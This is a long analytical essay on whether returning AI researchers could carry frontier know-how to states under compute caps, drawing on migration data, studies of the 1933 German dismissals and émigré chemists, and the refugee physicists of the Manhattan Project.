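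Recruiters counted more than 30 senior US-based researchers who moved to China in twelve months, up from single digits the year before, according to InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες*, a Greek report from April 2026. Mint's *China’s best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* describes one of these recruiters, Allen Sun, who booked a trip to California as soon as Meta announced that it would lay off 10% of its staff. Some of his Chinese clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley pay.

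Recruiters profit from the impression that everyone is moving, so their numbers call for caution. Thirty is also a modest number. Even at the old rate of 1.7% a year, about 50 of the estimated 3,100 China-educated NeurIPS authors in the United States would return to China each year. "Senior" researchers are a smaller group than conference authors, but the recruiters don't give its size, so nobody can turn their 30 into a rate. The increase from single digits is better evidence of a change than the 30 itself. Mint also cites a count by Zhaopin, a Chinese recruitment platform, showing that the number of recent graduates returning to China to look for work rose 12% in 2025, but this count isn't specific to AI.

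Data on new doctorates provide stronger evidence. SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford research brief, reports that more than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned US science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. For more recent graduates the figure was about 83% as of 2023, so about 17% had left, or 3.7% a year, roughly twice the rate among Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred. This count has the advantage of going by nationality instead of first degree, but it covers all of science and engineering, and not everyone who left the United States went to China.

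Some of the hundred may still return. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage website that tracks people by the year of their doctorate, puts the usual gap between doctorate and return at seven to ten years. If that holds up, anyone who finished a doctorate around 2019 was only just reaching the usual time for a return when Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up. However, a professor with tenure, a mortgage and children in an American school becomes less likely to leave each year.

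The number of potential returnees may be shrinking too. InfoCom reports that the share of Tsinghua engineers who apply to American institutions fell from 50% before 2020 to 20% in 2026. American visa rules and Chinese travel restrictions affect these choices. Fewer departures today should mean fewer people bringing foreign know-how back in the 2030s, even if a larger fraction of those who leave come home.

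The founders and recruiters interviewed for CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* describe a selective return to China rather than a general one. Will Wang, who left Apple in 2018 and later founded a smart-glasses company in Shenzhen, said he would have needed to be in Silicon Valley to lead in AI, but China was the place to build hardware.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people listed as authors on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that includes authors' institutions, and found affiliations for 201 people. Of these, 111 had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at a US institution at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

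The same two researchers published an update through the Hoover Institution in June 2026, covering seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Length of stay in America didn't predict whether a person remained there, but only 13 people had stayed five years or more, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

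Looking people up by name can produce inaccurate career records. In the 2025 data, 15 DeepSeek authors had current US affiliations, including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It seems more likely that the catalogue combined the records of two people with the same name than that a children's hospital employed a DeepSeek author. Combining two careers makes a person look more mobile than they are, so the share who never left China may be higher than 53.5%. It could also be lower, because someone who took a master's degree abroad but published nothing there would appear never to have left.

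The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model credits 30 people for data annotation and 17 for business and compliance, so not all the authors were researchers. This doesn't overturn the main finding that a company near the frontier drew more than half of its traceable authors from people with no recorded foreign experience. Zegart and Johnston go further and describe the returnees as a "one-way knowledge transfer" to China. Their data can show that a person spent a year at an American university, but not what she learned there or whether DeepSeek used it.

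### How 10% and 70% can both be right

Four counts of people who went abroad give four very different impressions of how many return.

| Count | Who was in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | China-educated researchers at US institutions in 2019 | 10% in China six years later |
| SCCEI | Chinese nationals with recent US science and engineering doctorates | About 17% had left the United States after five years |
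| The Economist, cited in The Business Times | Chinese AI researchers at NeurIPS with foreign graduate degrees | 12% back in China in 2019, 28% in 2025 |
| Hoover Institution | DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries | 70% ended up in China |

The Hoover figure is so high because everyone in the pool had worked on a DeepSeek paper. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in California, 100 of them go home, and five of those join a laboratory in Hangzhou. A study of the laboratory's staff with foreign experience would find a return rate of 100%, even though 90% of the original thousand stayed in America. Mistaken identities and people who moved abroad after working on a paper may partly explain why Hoover's figure is 70% rather than 100%.

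Sheehan and Zhuang's pool has the opposite bias. It includes only people who were still in America in 2019, so it omits anyone who, for example, earned an American doctorate and went straight home in 2015. Those who remained had already shown some inclination to stay.

The Economist's pool mixes established researchers with new graduates, and new graduates move more easily. If 10% of the established researchers had gone home and 40% of the new graduates had, a pool with 60% new graduates would give exactly 28%. (Those proportions are invented, but they show that the figures needn't conflict.)

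The rise from 12% to 28% probably overstates the change in people's behaviour. The count includes only researchers who publish at NeurIPS, and Chinese institutions now produce far more of its papers. A returnee who published nothing there in 2019 and two papers in 2025 would raise the percentage without having moved in that period. A researcher at an American laboratory who stopped publishing because her employer had become secretive would also raise it. Studies that follow individuals are a more reliable guide to how likely a researcher is to move, and they suggest a rough figure of 2% to 4% a year.

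### Whether a few senior people matter more than the average

Yang Zhilin earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, did research at Google Brain and Meta, and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. Yang is one of the ten returnees among Sheehan and Zhuang's hundred researchers. Of the other nine, one also founded a company, two took leading roles at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities.

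Three more recent returnees came from frontier companies. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google who had helped develop its Gemini models, joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2025 and now heads research for its AI arm. Yao Shunyu led work on AI agents at OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026. Returnees are still few, but many hold key posts, according to the Business Times.

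The DeepSeek data give some support to the idea that these few matter more. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, ten (about a third) had spent their whole recorded careers in China, compared with 53.5% of all authors with known affiliations. In the 2025 study, authors with American experience had about twice as many citations on average as the full group. Foreign experience seems to be more common among the team's core members, but this may be because strong students are more likely both to go abroad and to end up in charge.

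The famous cases are also famous because they went well. Newspapers don't write about engineers who move home for family reasons and take ordinary software jobs. Tencent says that activity on its Hunyuan models increased noticeably after Yao arrived, but a company would be expected to say that about an expensive new chief scientist. Chinese firms were also building strong models before Wu, Yao and Zhou came back, including DeepSeek, which released its best-known model in January 2025.

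The four researchers also differ in what knowledge they could have contributed. Moonshot's founder had worked in American research groups, but nothing in his published career suggests that he brought a frontier laboratory's latest training recipe. Wu, Yao and Zhou are much closer to the case that would worry someone drafting an agreement, because they came from companies that were then building frontier models.

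A low average return rate can still make it likely that at least one researcher goes home in a given year. If a frontier laboratory employs 100 researchers from a forgoing state, and each has a 1.7% chance of going home in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 82%. If each of them knew everything important, the laboratory's methods would reach the forgoing state in most years, and halving the return rate would still leave a 58% chance each year.

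But a large laboratory divides its work, so one engineer may know how to prepare the training data while another knows how to keep the chips running. If reproducing the whole method takes ten specialists, the same laboratory would take about six years to lose that many, and much of what the first ones knew would be out of date by then. A research director knows more of the whole method than any specialist but, like the go-betweens in the laser study, may not be able to teach it. An agreement would have more difficulty dealing with ten specialists who have worked together and accept jobs at the same company in the same month.

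## Natural experiments on scientists who move

Career records can show that ten specialists joined the same company, but not what the company would have achieved without them. Comparing laboratories that attract many foreign researchers with laboratories that attract few doesn't settle this, because researchers prefer places that are already doing well and might have improved anyway.

Natural experiments avoid this problem, because a purge or the collapse of a state moves scientists whether or not their departments are doing well. Economists compare how much the affected departments or fields changed with how much similar, unaffected ones did. If both groups would otherwise have changed by about the same amount, the difference between the two changes is the effect of gaining or losing the scientists.

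### Who lost their posts in 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after the Nazi Party took power, the German government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university staff who weren't. Paragraph 3 forced out anyone "not of Aryan descent", and a decree defined this to include baptised Christians with one Jewish grandparent. Paragraph 4 allowed the government to dismiss people whose political past it distrusted. Staff who had been in service since August 1914, had fought at the front or had lost a father or son in the war could stay until the government withdrew that exemption in 1935.

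*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) cites a count of 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15% of the 7,266 researchers at German universities. In mathematics the government removed 41 of 224 professors, or 18%, including Richard Courant and John von Neumann. The dismissed professors were younger than the colleagues who kept their posts, and their recent papers accounted for 47% of the citations that German mathematics professors' work eventually received. Most emigrated at once, and the largest number eventually settled in the United States. Very few stayed in Germany, and most of those died in concentration camps or killed themselves.

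The losses were uneven, which makes a comparison possible. Göttingen lost ten of its 17 mathematics professors and Berlin lost five of 13, while Munich and Hamburg lost none. Of the 33 departments, 18 lost someone, and the other 15 are the comparison group. The government's other university policies, such as limits on new enrolments, applied everywhere, so they should have affected both groups about equally.

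The number of people who left is a poor measure of the damage. In ten of the 18 departments, the average quality of the staff (measured by citations) rose because the dismissed professors had been cited less than those who remained, while Göttingen and Berlin lost their leading professors.

### What German departments lost

The harm was clearest among doctoral students. Waldinger followed 690 people who earned mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. About 24% published their dissertation in a top journal, and 19% eventually became full professors. A one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's staff, roughly the difference between an average department and a good one, raised the chance of publishing in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average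 of about 11. Students whose departments lost their best professors missed out on these advantages, and the effects lasted for their whole careers.

By contrast, *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) found no evidence that scientists who kept their posts produced less after losing a colleague in the same department, even an excellent one. The study tracked physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone who works near a skilled scientist picks up some of that skill. But it may not apply to engineers on a large training run, because they can't work alone as university scientists in the 1930s often could.

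Departments declined anyway. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, attribute the lasting fall in output mainly to weaker hiring afterwards. Good scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that loses its leaders may still produce less research long after it has filled their posts.

The war provided a second natural experiment, because Allied bombs destroyed the buildings of some science departments and missed others. In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of losing scientists and losing physical capital. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted. Losing 10% of its physical capital reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered.

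The result supports the claim that a country can replace buildings more easily than a generation of leading scientists. It does not prove that people matter more than chips. Germany was free to rebuild its laboratories after the war, whereas a compute cap would stop a forgoing state from replacing missing chips. Mathematicians also need very little equipment.

The German loss was also much more sudden than ordinary migration. Career records suggest that perhaps 2% to 4% of China-educated researchers in the United States leave each year, and employers can replace them as they leave. A frontier state that excluded all its foreign researchers at once would be closer to the German case, and the evidence from Göttingen suggests that it would do itself lasting harm.

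### When a leading scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compares the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active with the co-authors of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by an average of 5% to 8% and did not recover. The fall was largest among co-authors who worked on problems similar to the dead scientist's, which suggests that they missed the scientist's ideas and not only the contacts or the famous name.

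This can be consistent with the finding that German scientists did no worse after losing nearby colleagues, because a co-author works on the same problem, perhaps from another city, while a nearby colleague may work on something else. If the German result holds for AI, a laboratory worried about departures should consider who works with whom as well as how many people are leaving.

A death is also a more complete loss than a resignation, because an engineer who has moved to Hangzhou can still answer an old colleague's question by phone if both employers allow it. The 5% to 8% figure is therefore more likely to overstate than to understate how much co-authors lose when a colleague emigrates, at least in open science.

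### What the United States gained

The effect on the country that receives the scientists matters more to a state that forgoes frontier AI. Moser and her co-authors studied chemistry, where patents are a fairly good record of invention. German and Austrian universities had 535 chemistry professors and junior lecturers. The authorities dismissed 93 of them between 1933 and 1941, and 26 of those dismissed went on to work in the United States.

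The study tests whether American inventors then produced more patents in the émigrés' fields. It sorts patents into 166 classes used by the US Patent Office. Sixty contain at least one patent by an émigré. The other 106, which contain patents by other German chemists but none by an émigré, are the comparison group. The counts leave out the émigrés' own patents.

| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | 1920–32 | 1933–70 | Change |
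|---|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 | +138 |
| 106 classes with patents by other German chemists only | 218 | 249 | +30 |

American patenting grew in both groups, and the growth in the comparison classes suggests that about 30 of the 138 extra patents would have come without the émigrés, which leaves 108. After adjusting for the age of each field, patenting by foreigners, and agreements between firms to share patents, Moser and colleagues estimate the gain at 75 patents per class per year, with a standard error of 19. That is an increase of 31% relative to the average in the comparison classes (95% interval roughly 16% to 47%). The published version, *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014), has the same headline figure.

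One objection is that the émigrés, once in America, could have chosen fields that were about to grow. The study therefore uses the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. These predict the émigrés' later fields, but the chemists chose them when they had no reason to plan for an American career. This method gives a larger increase of 71%, with a very wide 95% interval of roughly 23% to 118%.

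The larger estimate would make sense if prejudice had pushed émigrés into less promising work. The chemical company DuPont rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. Arnold Weissberger failed to get a university post in Britain, where he was also considered "unsuitable for industry", and only then moved to Rochester, New York. He later held a patent with a colleague at Eastman Kodak.

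Even 31% may be too high. Of all the checks in the study, allowing each class to continue its own trend from before 1933 reduces the estimates most. The total also seems far too large for 26 professors to have caused by themselves. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes over 38 years comes to about 170,000, though some patents count in more than one class. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields are also a proxy for the fields of a larger group of refugees. They name 34 younger chemists who moved to the United States, and probably many others are missing from the records. The study is therefore better evidence that the whole migration helped American chemistry than that any one professor did.

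### Newcomers and the time they took

Existing American inventors gained nothing from the émigrés, and by some estimates became slightly less likely to patent. The growth came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' patent classes. About 58 more of them entered each class per year than the comparison would predict, and three-quarters had never patented in any of the 166 classes.

Those newcomers took a long time to appear in large numbers. Before 1933 the émigré classes had fewer American patents than the comparison classes, by a roughly constant margin. The émigré classes then gained on the others, most of all in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the average émigré professor was around retirement age. The 47 people who shared a patent with an émigré show the same delay. They had eight patents between them before 1933 and 568 afterwards, with the sharpest rise after 1940. The study selected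 these people because they went on to patent with an émigré, so their success partly reflects that selection. Émigré professors mattered mainly because they brought others into the field and trained them.

### When the field has no room to grow

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the United States after 1991 had a worse effect on the Americans already there. Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some fields and weak in others, so *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) could compare Americans whose work overlapped with theirs to those whose work didn't. The Americans with overlapping work published less after the Soviets arrived. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the drop, so there was little sign that American mathematics as a whole grew much.

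Moser and colleagues suggest that the two groups were competing for journal space and other resources that couldn't expand quickly. A later paper by Borjas and Doran found that Americans moved away from the fields where the Soviets were active. In chemistry, by contrast, the number of patents isn't fixed, and a firm could hire more chemists if the work was profitable. The studies agree that incumbents gained little, but differ on whether the field could absorb more people.

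A forgoing state under a compute cap would look more like the mathematics case. If its largest legal training run needs only one team, a returnee who leads that team displaces a local researcher who would have led it. The state gains the difference in skill between the two, which may be large, but it doesn't gain an extra team. Returnees don't displace local researchers in work that needs few chips, such as looking for more efficient training methods, because ten extra people can try ten extra ideas.

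China's Young Thousand Talents programme, which paid early-career scientists to return from abroad, is the closest of these cases to route A. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) found that the programme attracted good scientists, but mostly not the very best. The returnees went on to publish more than comparable scientists who had stayed overseas. The gain was mainly in papers that listed the returnee as last author, the position many sciences give to the head of the laboratory. Larger grants and teams could explain the gain.

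This isn't a clean natural experiment, because the scientists chose whether to return, and those with the most to gain from their own laboratory were more likely to accept. It still helps explain why returnees were productive at home. They had money and staff from the government as well as foreign know-how. A forgoing state could also offer AI researchers money and staff, but under a compute cap it couldn't offer them a frontier-scale cluster of chips.

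### How far this evidence reaches frontier AI

The American study leaves out the physicists, the part of the 1933 migration that most resembles frontier AI. Moser and colleagues chose chemistry partly because émigré physicists, including those who worked on the atomic bomb, produced knowledge that was often classified and rarely patented. AI companies also keep their training recipes secret, though for commercial reasons, so a researcher who took a valuable recipe to a new employer might have no effect on the number of papers or patents.

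The measures can mislead in the other direction too. Fifty well-cited papers on language models don't give a country the ability to train a frontier model, which also takes chips and people who can keep them running together. A company that trains such a model and publishes nothing would score zero in most of these studies. Secrecy agreements or noncompetes may also bind its staff, which could slow the spread of their knowledge in ways that the academic cases can't show.

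The timescales also differ, since chemistry took about twenty years to show the full effect of the émigrés, while a data mixture or a set of training settings may be out of date within a year or so. The natural experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a returnee's recent knowledge of training methods would help a forbidden training run within months. They are much more informative about a returnee who teaches. Five of the ten researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang found back in China had become professors at top universities, and over time the number of capable students they train matters more than what they know about last year's models. In a forgoing state, a compute cap would leave that teaching entirely legal, and twenty years of it could produce a large group of people ready to resume frontier work if the agreement ended.

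## Émigré scientists from fascist Europe and the Manhattan Project

Fascist governments drove many physicists out of Germany, Austria and Italy in the 1930s. These émigrés, whom the patent study of chemists left out, helped the United States build the first atomic bombs, while Germany built none. Their migration may explain part of that difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the Manhattan Project also had about $2 billion and the world's largest industrial economy.

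### Nine refugees

| Émigré | Departure | Main work on the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard (Hungarian) | Fled Berlin for England in 1933; in the US from 1938 | Idea of the chain reaction; letter to Roosevelt |
| Eugene Wigner (Hungarian) | Lost his Berlin post in 1933; already partly at Princeton | Design of the plutonium-producing reactors |
| Edward Teller (Hungarian) | Left Göttingen in 1933; in Washington from 1935 | Early bomb design; hydrogen bomb studies |
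| John von Neumann (Hungarian) | Lost his Berlin post in 1933; already at Princeton | Implosion |
| Hans Bethe (German) | Lost his Tübingen post in 1933; at Cornell from 1935 | Head of theory at Los Alamos |
| Rudolf Peierls (German) | In Cambridge in 1933 and stayed in Britain | 1940 memorandum; theory of implosion |
| Otto Frisch (Austrian) | Lost his Hamburg post in 1933; in Birmingham from 1939 | 1940 memorandum; critical-mass experiments |
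| Enrico Fermi (Italian) | Left in 1938 because race laws affected his Jewish wife | First nuclear reactor |
| Emilio Segrè (Italian) | Lost his Palermo post in 1938 while visiting Berkeley | Measurements on plutonium |

All nine refugees were already outside Germany and Italy in January 1939, when two Berlin chemists, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, published their evidence that uranium atoms can split (fission). Nobody had a bomb design yet, so the refugees could not bring one, unlike an engineer who goes home with a rival's training settings. They brought their training in physics and a strong fear of what Germany might do with the discovery.

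### Szilard's chain reaction and the letter to Roosevelt

A neutron that hits a uranium nucleus can split it, releasing more neutrons that can split more nuclei. If each fission causes at least one more on average, the reaction keeps itself going. Szilard thought of such a chain reaction while crossing a London street in September 1933, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. He didn't yet know of any element that would sustain one.

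Szilard had no university post when news of fission reached him in January 1939. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and on 3 March he and Walter Zinn saw neutrons coming from split uranium in a laboratory at Columbia University. Fermi's group in the same building and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris made the same discovery at about that time, so physicists would have learned this without Szilard.

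Szilard's more unusual contribution was to treat the result as dangerous. He recalls in *America 1938 through November 1940* that Fermi first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", because he put the chance of a chain reaction at only ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". Szilard asked physicists in several countries to withhold their results, but Joliot-Curie refused and published his.

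That summer Szilard worried that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. He and Wigner asked Albert Einstein to help warn the Belgians, and the warning grew into a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Roosevelt heard about it on 11 October and set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for materials the following February, but the United States still had no bomb project. *British Mission*, a Los Alamos history, says that the letter led only to a basic programme of reactor research.

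### The Frisch-Peierls memorandum

The argument that changed British and later American policy came from Birmingham in March 1940. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting, and only 0.7% uranium-235. Physicists had mostly thought about slow neutrons, which split uranium-235 most easily. Frisch and Peierls (1940) asked what fast neutrons would do in a lump of nearly pure uranium-235 in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*.

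With slow neutrons, the number of neutrons takes at least a ten-thousandth of a second to multiply by about 2.7. By then the hot uranium has expanded enough for neutrons to escape, and the reaction stops after an explosion not much bigger than an ordinary one. With fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, the same multiplication takes about four billionths of a second, 25,000 times less, so much of the energy comes out before the uranium flies apart.

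Next, Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount in which the reaction keeps going. In a small sphere, too many neutrons escape through the surface. They assumed that almost every collision causes a fission and that each fission releases 2.3 neutrons, which gave a critical radius of 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They took this distance to be 2.6 centimetres, which gave a radius of 2.1 centimetres and a mass of 600 grams.

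A reply beneath Wellerstein's *The plot against Leo Szilard* (2015) gives the true critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 as about 50 kilograms, some 80 times Frisch and Peierls's estimate. Nobody had measured how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and Frisch and Peierls had assumed far too high a value. The true radius is about four times theirs, and mass grows with the cube of the radius. They also proposed separating the uranium by thermal diffusion, which later worked poorly with uranium, and thought the cost "certainly not prohibitive".

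Even so, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis fundamentally sound. The error may have helped, because officials were more likely to pay for a pound of uranium-235 than for a hundredweight. The memorandum also contained no secret know-how of the kind the laser builders had passed on in person. Frisch and Peierls noted that all the theoretical data had already been published, so they feared that a German physicist might have had the same idea.

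Britain had been moving resources away from uranium research. According to *The British Mission*, the memorandum was the turning point, and officials soon set up what became the MAUD Committee to study a bomb. In the summer of 1941, the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, with a critical mass of about 11 kilograms. American physicists were slower to recognize the importance of fast neutrons. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes an American review from May 1941 that still discussed slow-neutron bombs, although Americans had attended MAUD meetings. Mark Oliphant, the head of physics at Birmingham, crossed the Atlantic later that year to press the case.

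### Fermi's reactor

*Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) reports that Oliphant had also visited Fermi in the spring of 1941 and found that he "had no interest in atomic bombs". Fermi wanted to make a reactor work. But reactors had by then become a second route to a bomb, because they turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, which also splits. Separating plutonium from uranium chemically is much easier than separating uranium isotopes from each other. American scientists at Berkeley made the first samples of plutonium, and Segrè helped show that it would split.

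Fermi's reactor was a pile of graphite blocks with uranium inside. The graphite slowed the neutrons so that they would split uranium-235 before uranium-238 could absorb them. On 2 December 1942, under the stands of a Chicago football stadium, the pile produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction. It used more than 350,000 kilograms of graphite and about 40,000 kilograms of uranium metal and oxide. In 1939, Fermi and Szilard could not raise $35,000 for a much smaller quantity.

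Wigner's group designed the much larger reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and the chemical company DuPont built them. Fermi put the first piece of uranium into one of them himself, according to the Department of Energy's *Enrico Fermi*.

### Implosion at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico opened in 1943 under J. Robert Oppenheimer, an American, with Bethe in charge of theory. The laboratory first planned gun bombs for both uranium and plutonium. In 1944, Segrè's group found that plutonium from a reactor gives off too many stray neutrons for a gun bomb. The reaction would start before the gun had fully joined the two pieces of plutonium, and the bomb would fizzle.

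Los Alamos therefore turned to implosion, which squeezes the plutonium so fast that stray neutrons have little time to start the chain reaction too early. Seth Neddermeyer, another American, had proposed the method. Von Neumann worked out that a more violent implosion would compress the metal, so a bomb would need less of it, and he helped design the explosive charges that shaped the blast into an inward-moving sphere. Peierls took over much of the theory from Teller, who preferred to work on a hydrogen bomb. The detonators had to fire within about a microsecond of one another, and Popp and colleagues say this was certainly the hardest problem that Los Alamos solved.

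The number of bombs the United States would have also depended on implosion. By mid-August 1945 the uranium plants had produced enough for one bomb, while Hanford was approaching enough plutonium for a bomb about every ten days. The émigrés' contribution to this is hard to separate out because American, British and refugee scientists worked on implosion together.

### Enemy aliens and security risks

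When Britain declared war in September 1939, Frisch and Peierls became enemy aliens, citizens of a hostile country living in Britain. The biographical chapter *1940–45* says that a tribunal left Peierls with few restrictions on his private life, but that limits on his war work caused trouble for months after he became a British subject in February 1940. The University of Birmingham's *Rudolf Peierls* says that the two "enemy aliens" could not see their own memorandum again once officials had classified it. Only Frisch was still legally an enemy alien by then.

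Oliphant's department was also developing the magnetron, a device that made compact and precise radar possible. Rules meant to keep foreigners out of Britain's most sensitive research barred the two refugees from radar, the more urgent secret, which left them time for fission. Most British physicists thought fission was a distant prospect, but the work the refugees started on it turned out to be even more sensitive than radar. This was luck, and the United States handled Bethe differently, clearing him for radar work before he went to Los Alamos. But scientists who can't work in one field will usually find another, and an AI researcher whom a government bars from large training runs might turn to training methods that need less compute.

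American caution about émigrés probably delayed the project. In 1940, Szilard, Fermi and Wigner joined a technical group to advise on uranium, but the chairman opened its meeting by announcing that he would dissolve the group. He explained that if the reactor failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who weren't "American citizens of long standing". Szilard says that uranium work then stood still for six months. He had his own grievance, but his account fits the timing of Columbia's $40,000 contract, which came only after Washington had reorganised the programme.

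Army intelligence reported in August 1940 that Fermi was a Fascist and Szilard pro-German, and advised against giving either secret work. Fermi later received clearance anyway, but Szilard was never cleared for Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, distrusted Szilard throughout the war. In October 1942, after hearing that Szilard might leave, Groves had a letter drafted asking the Attorney General to intern him. The letter, which Wellerstein reproduces, was never sent.

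Agents followed Szilard for years and found nothing. He sometimes shook them off and then, on cold days, invited them for coffee. When security officials suggested ending the surveillance in June 1943, Groves answered that one letter or phone call every three months would be enough to pass on vital information, and by that reasoning no amount of surveillance could have cleared Szilard.

Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research, thought it better to hire a scientist whose clearance was in doubt than "to leave him entirely without control". In February 1942 he gave the example of Arthur Compton, the American who ran the Chicago laboratory. The Navy wouldn't clear Compton because he had signed too many petitions.

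Groves also compartmentalized the project, so most people knew only what their own jobs required. Szilard complained that this slowed the research, which made Groves more suspicious of him. Security officials treated Szilard as dangerous when he was only troublesome, while Klaus Fuchs, a quiet German émigré at Los Alamos, passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

### The industrial project

The Manhattan Project's design laboratory had cost about $74 million by the end of 1945, less than 4% of the project's $2 billion total, according to Popp and colleagues. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, and Hanford cost about $390 million.

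The Nuclear Museum lists only a few dozen refugees who took part in the Manhattan Project, and some of those were family members. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in mid-1944 and perhaps 485,000 over its lifetime. At Hanford, DuPont hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average workforce of 22,500, because so many left the remote site. Oak Ridge used nearly 1% of American electricity by the end of the war. Copper was scarce, so its engineers borrowed more than 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets that separated uranium.

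### Why Germany had no bomb

Historians have proposed several explanations for Germany's failure, and they fit different stages of the war.

The low priority of Germany's uranium research explains most of what happened to it after 1941. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* argues that Germany's leaders "did not really try". Until late 1941 they expected to win without a new weapon. When the army then asked its physicists how soon they could deliver one, they said it would take a long time and a great deal of money, and the army kept the research at laboratory scale. Germany spent about 10 million marks on uranium research during the war and about 2 billion on the V-2 rocket.

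Resources would have been a problem even with more enthusiasm. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach for wartime Germany. They allow a small chance that Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs, but only if it had begun a large project by about mid-1940. Germany made about 13,700 kilograms of uranium metal during the whole war, while a single test reactor at Oak Ridge held 100,000. Germany also had no working cyclotron of any size when the United States had nine. Americans had used a cyclotron to make the first plutonium.

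The German physicists also misjudged the physics, most seriously in bomb theory. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, wrote only half a page on a nuclear explosive in a 42-page report on reactors. British intelligence's recordings of captured German scientists after Hiroshima suggest that he had never properly calculated a critical mass. An old story attributes the choice of heavy water for the reactors to a mistaken measurement of graphite by Walther Bothe, but PBS and Popp and colleagues both reject it. The measurement was correct for German graphite, which contained more impurities than the American kind.

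Heisenberg later claimed that he and his colleagues had deliberately misled the government to keep the bomb from Hitler, and HistoryNet names the journalist Thomas Powers as his best-known defender. The recordings make that hard to believe, because someone withholding a design would normally know roughly how much material it needs. Mark Walker, a historian of the German project, thinks that whether the physicists tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means.

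Germany's loss of physicists mattered most in 1940. Popp and colleagues consider the lack of a German counterpart to the Frisch-Peierls memorandum the greatest obstacle to a German bomb. Frisch and Peierls had both worked in Germany and had learned physics from many of the same teachers as the men who stayed. Without the expulsions, one of them might have written the memorandum for Berlin. However, the physicists who stayed could also have made the memorandum's calculation, but nobody asked them to.

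By mid-1942 the loss of physicists was no longer holding Germany back. Within a month or two of each other, Heisenberg's group in Leipzig and Fermi's in Chicago both had piles in which neutrons were multiplying. After that, only Fermi got tens of tons of uranium.

The émigrés were also well placed to judge what Germany was doing. The 1940 memorandum suggested finding out where Klaus Clusius was, since he had invented the best separation method then known. Peierls was later reassured to see in German journals that leading physicists were still publishing on other subjects, but Oppenheimer warned that such papers might be a deception. An inspector could track AI researchers in the same way, but would need other evidence too.

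### The project without the refugees

The United States would probably have built a bomb eventually without these nine people. By the spring of 1939, chain reactions were an obvious possibility to physicists everywhere, and Americans discovered plutonium and proposed implosion. The argument about fast neutrons would have been the hardest contribution to replace. Ernest Lawrence raised it in the United States in July 1941, but his colleagues already had access to the British discussions, so that date doesn't show how soon Americans would have thought of it on their own.

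Even a year's delay would have moved the first test from July 1945 to July 1946, when the war would very likely have been over. Congress might not have paid for Oak Ridge in peacetime. The refugees may therefore have changed history substantially even if they sped up the project only modestly.

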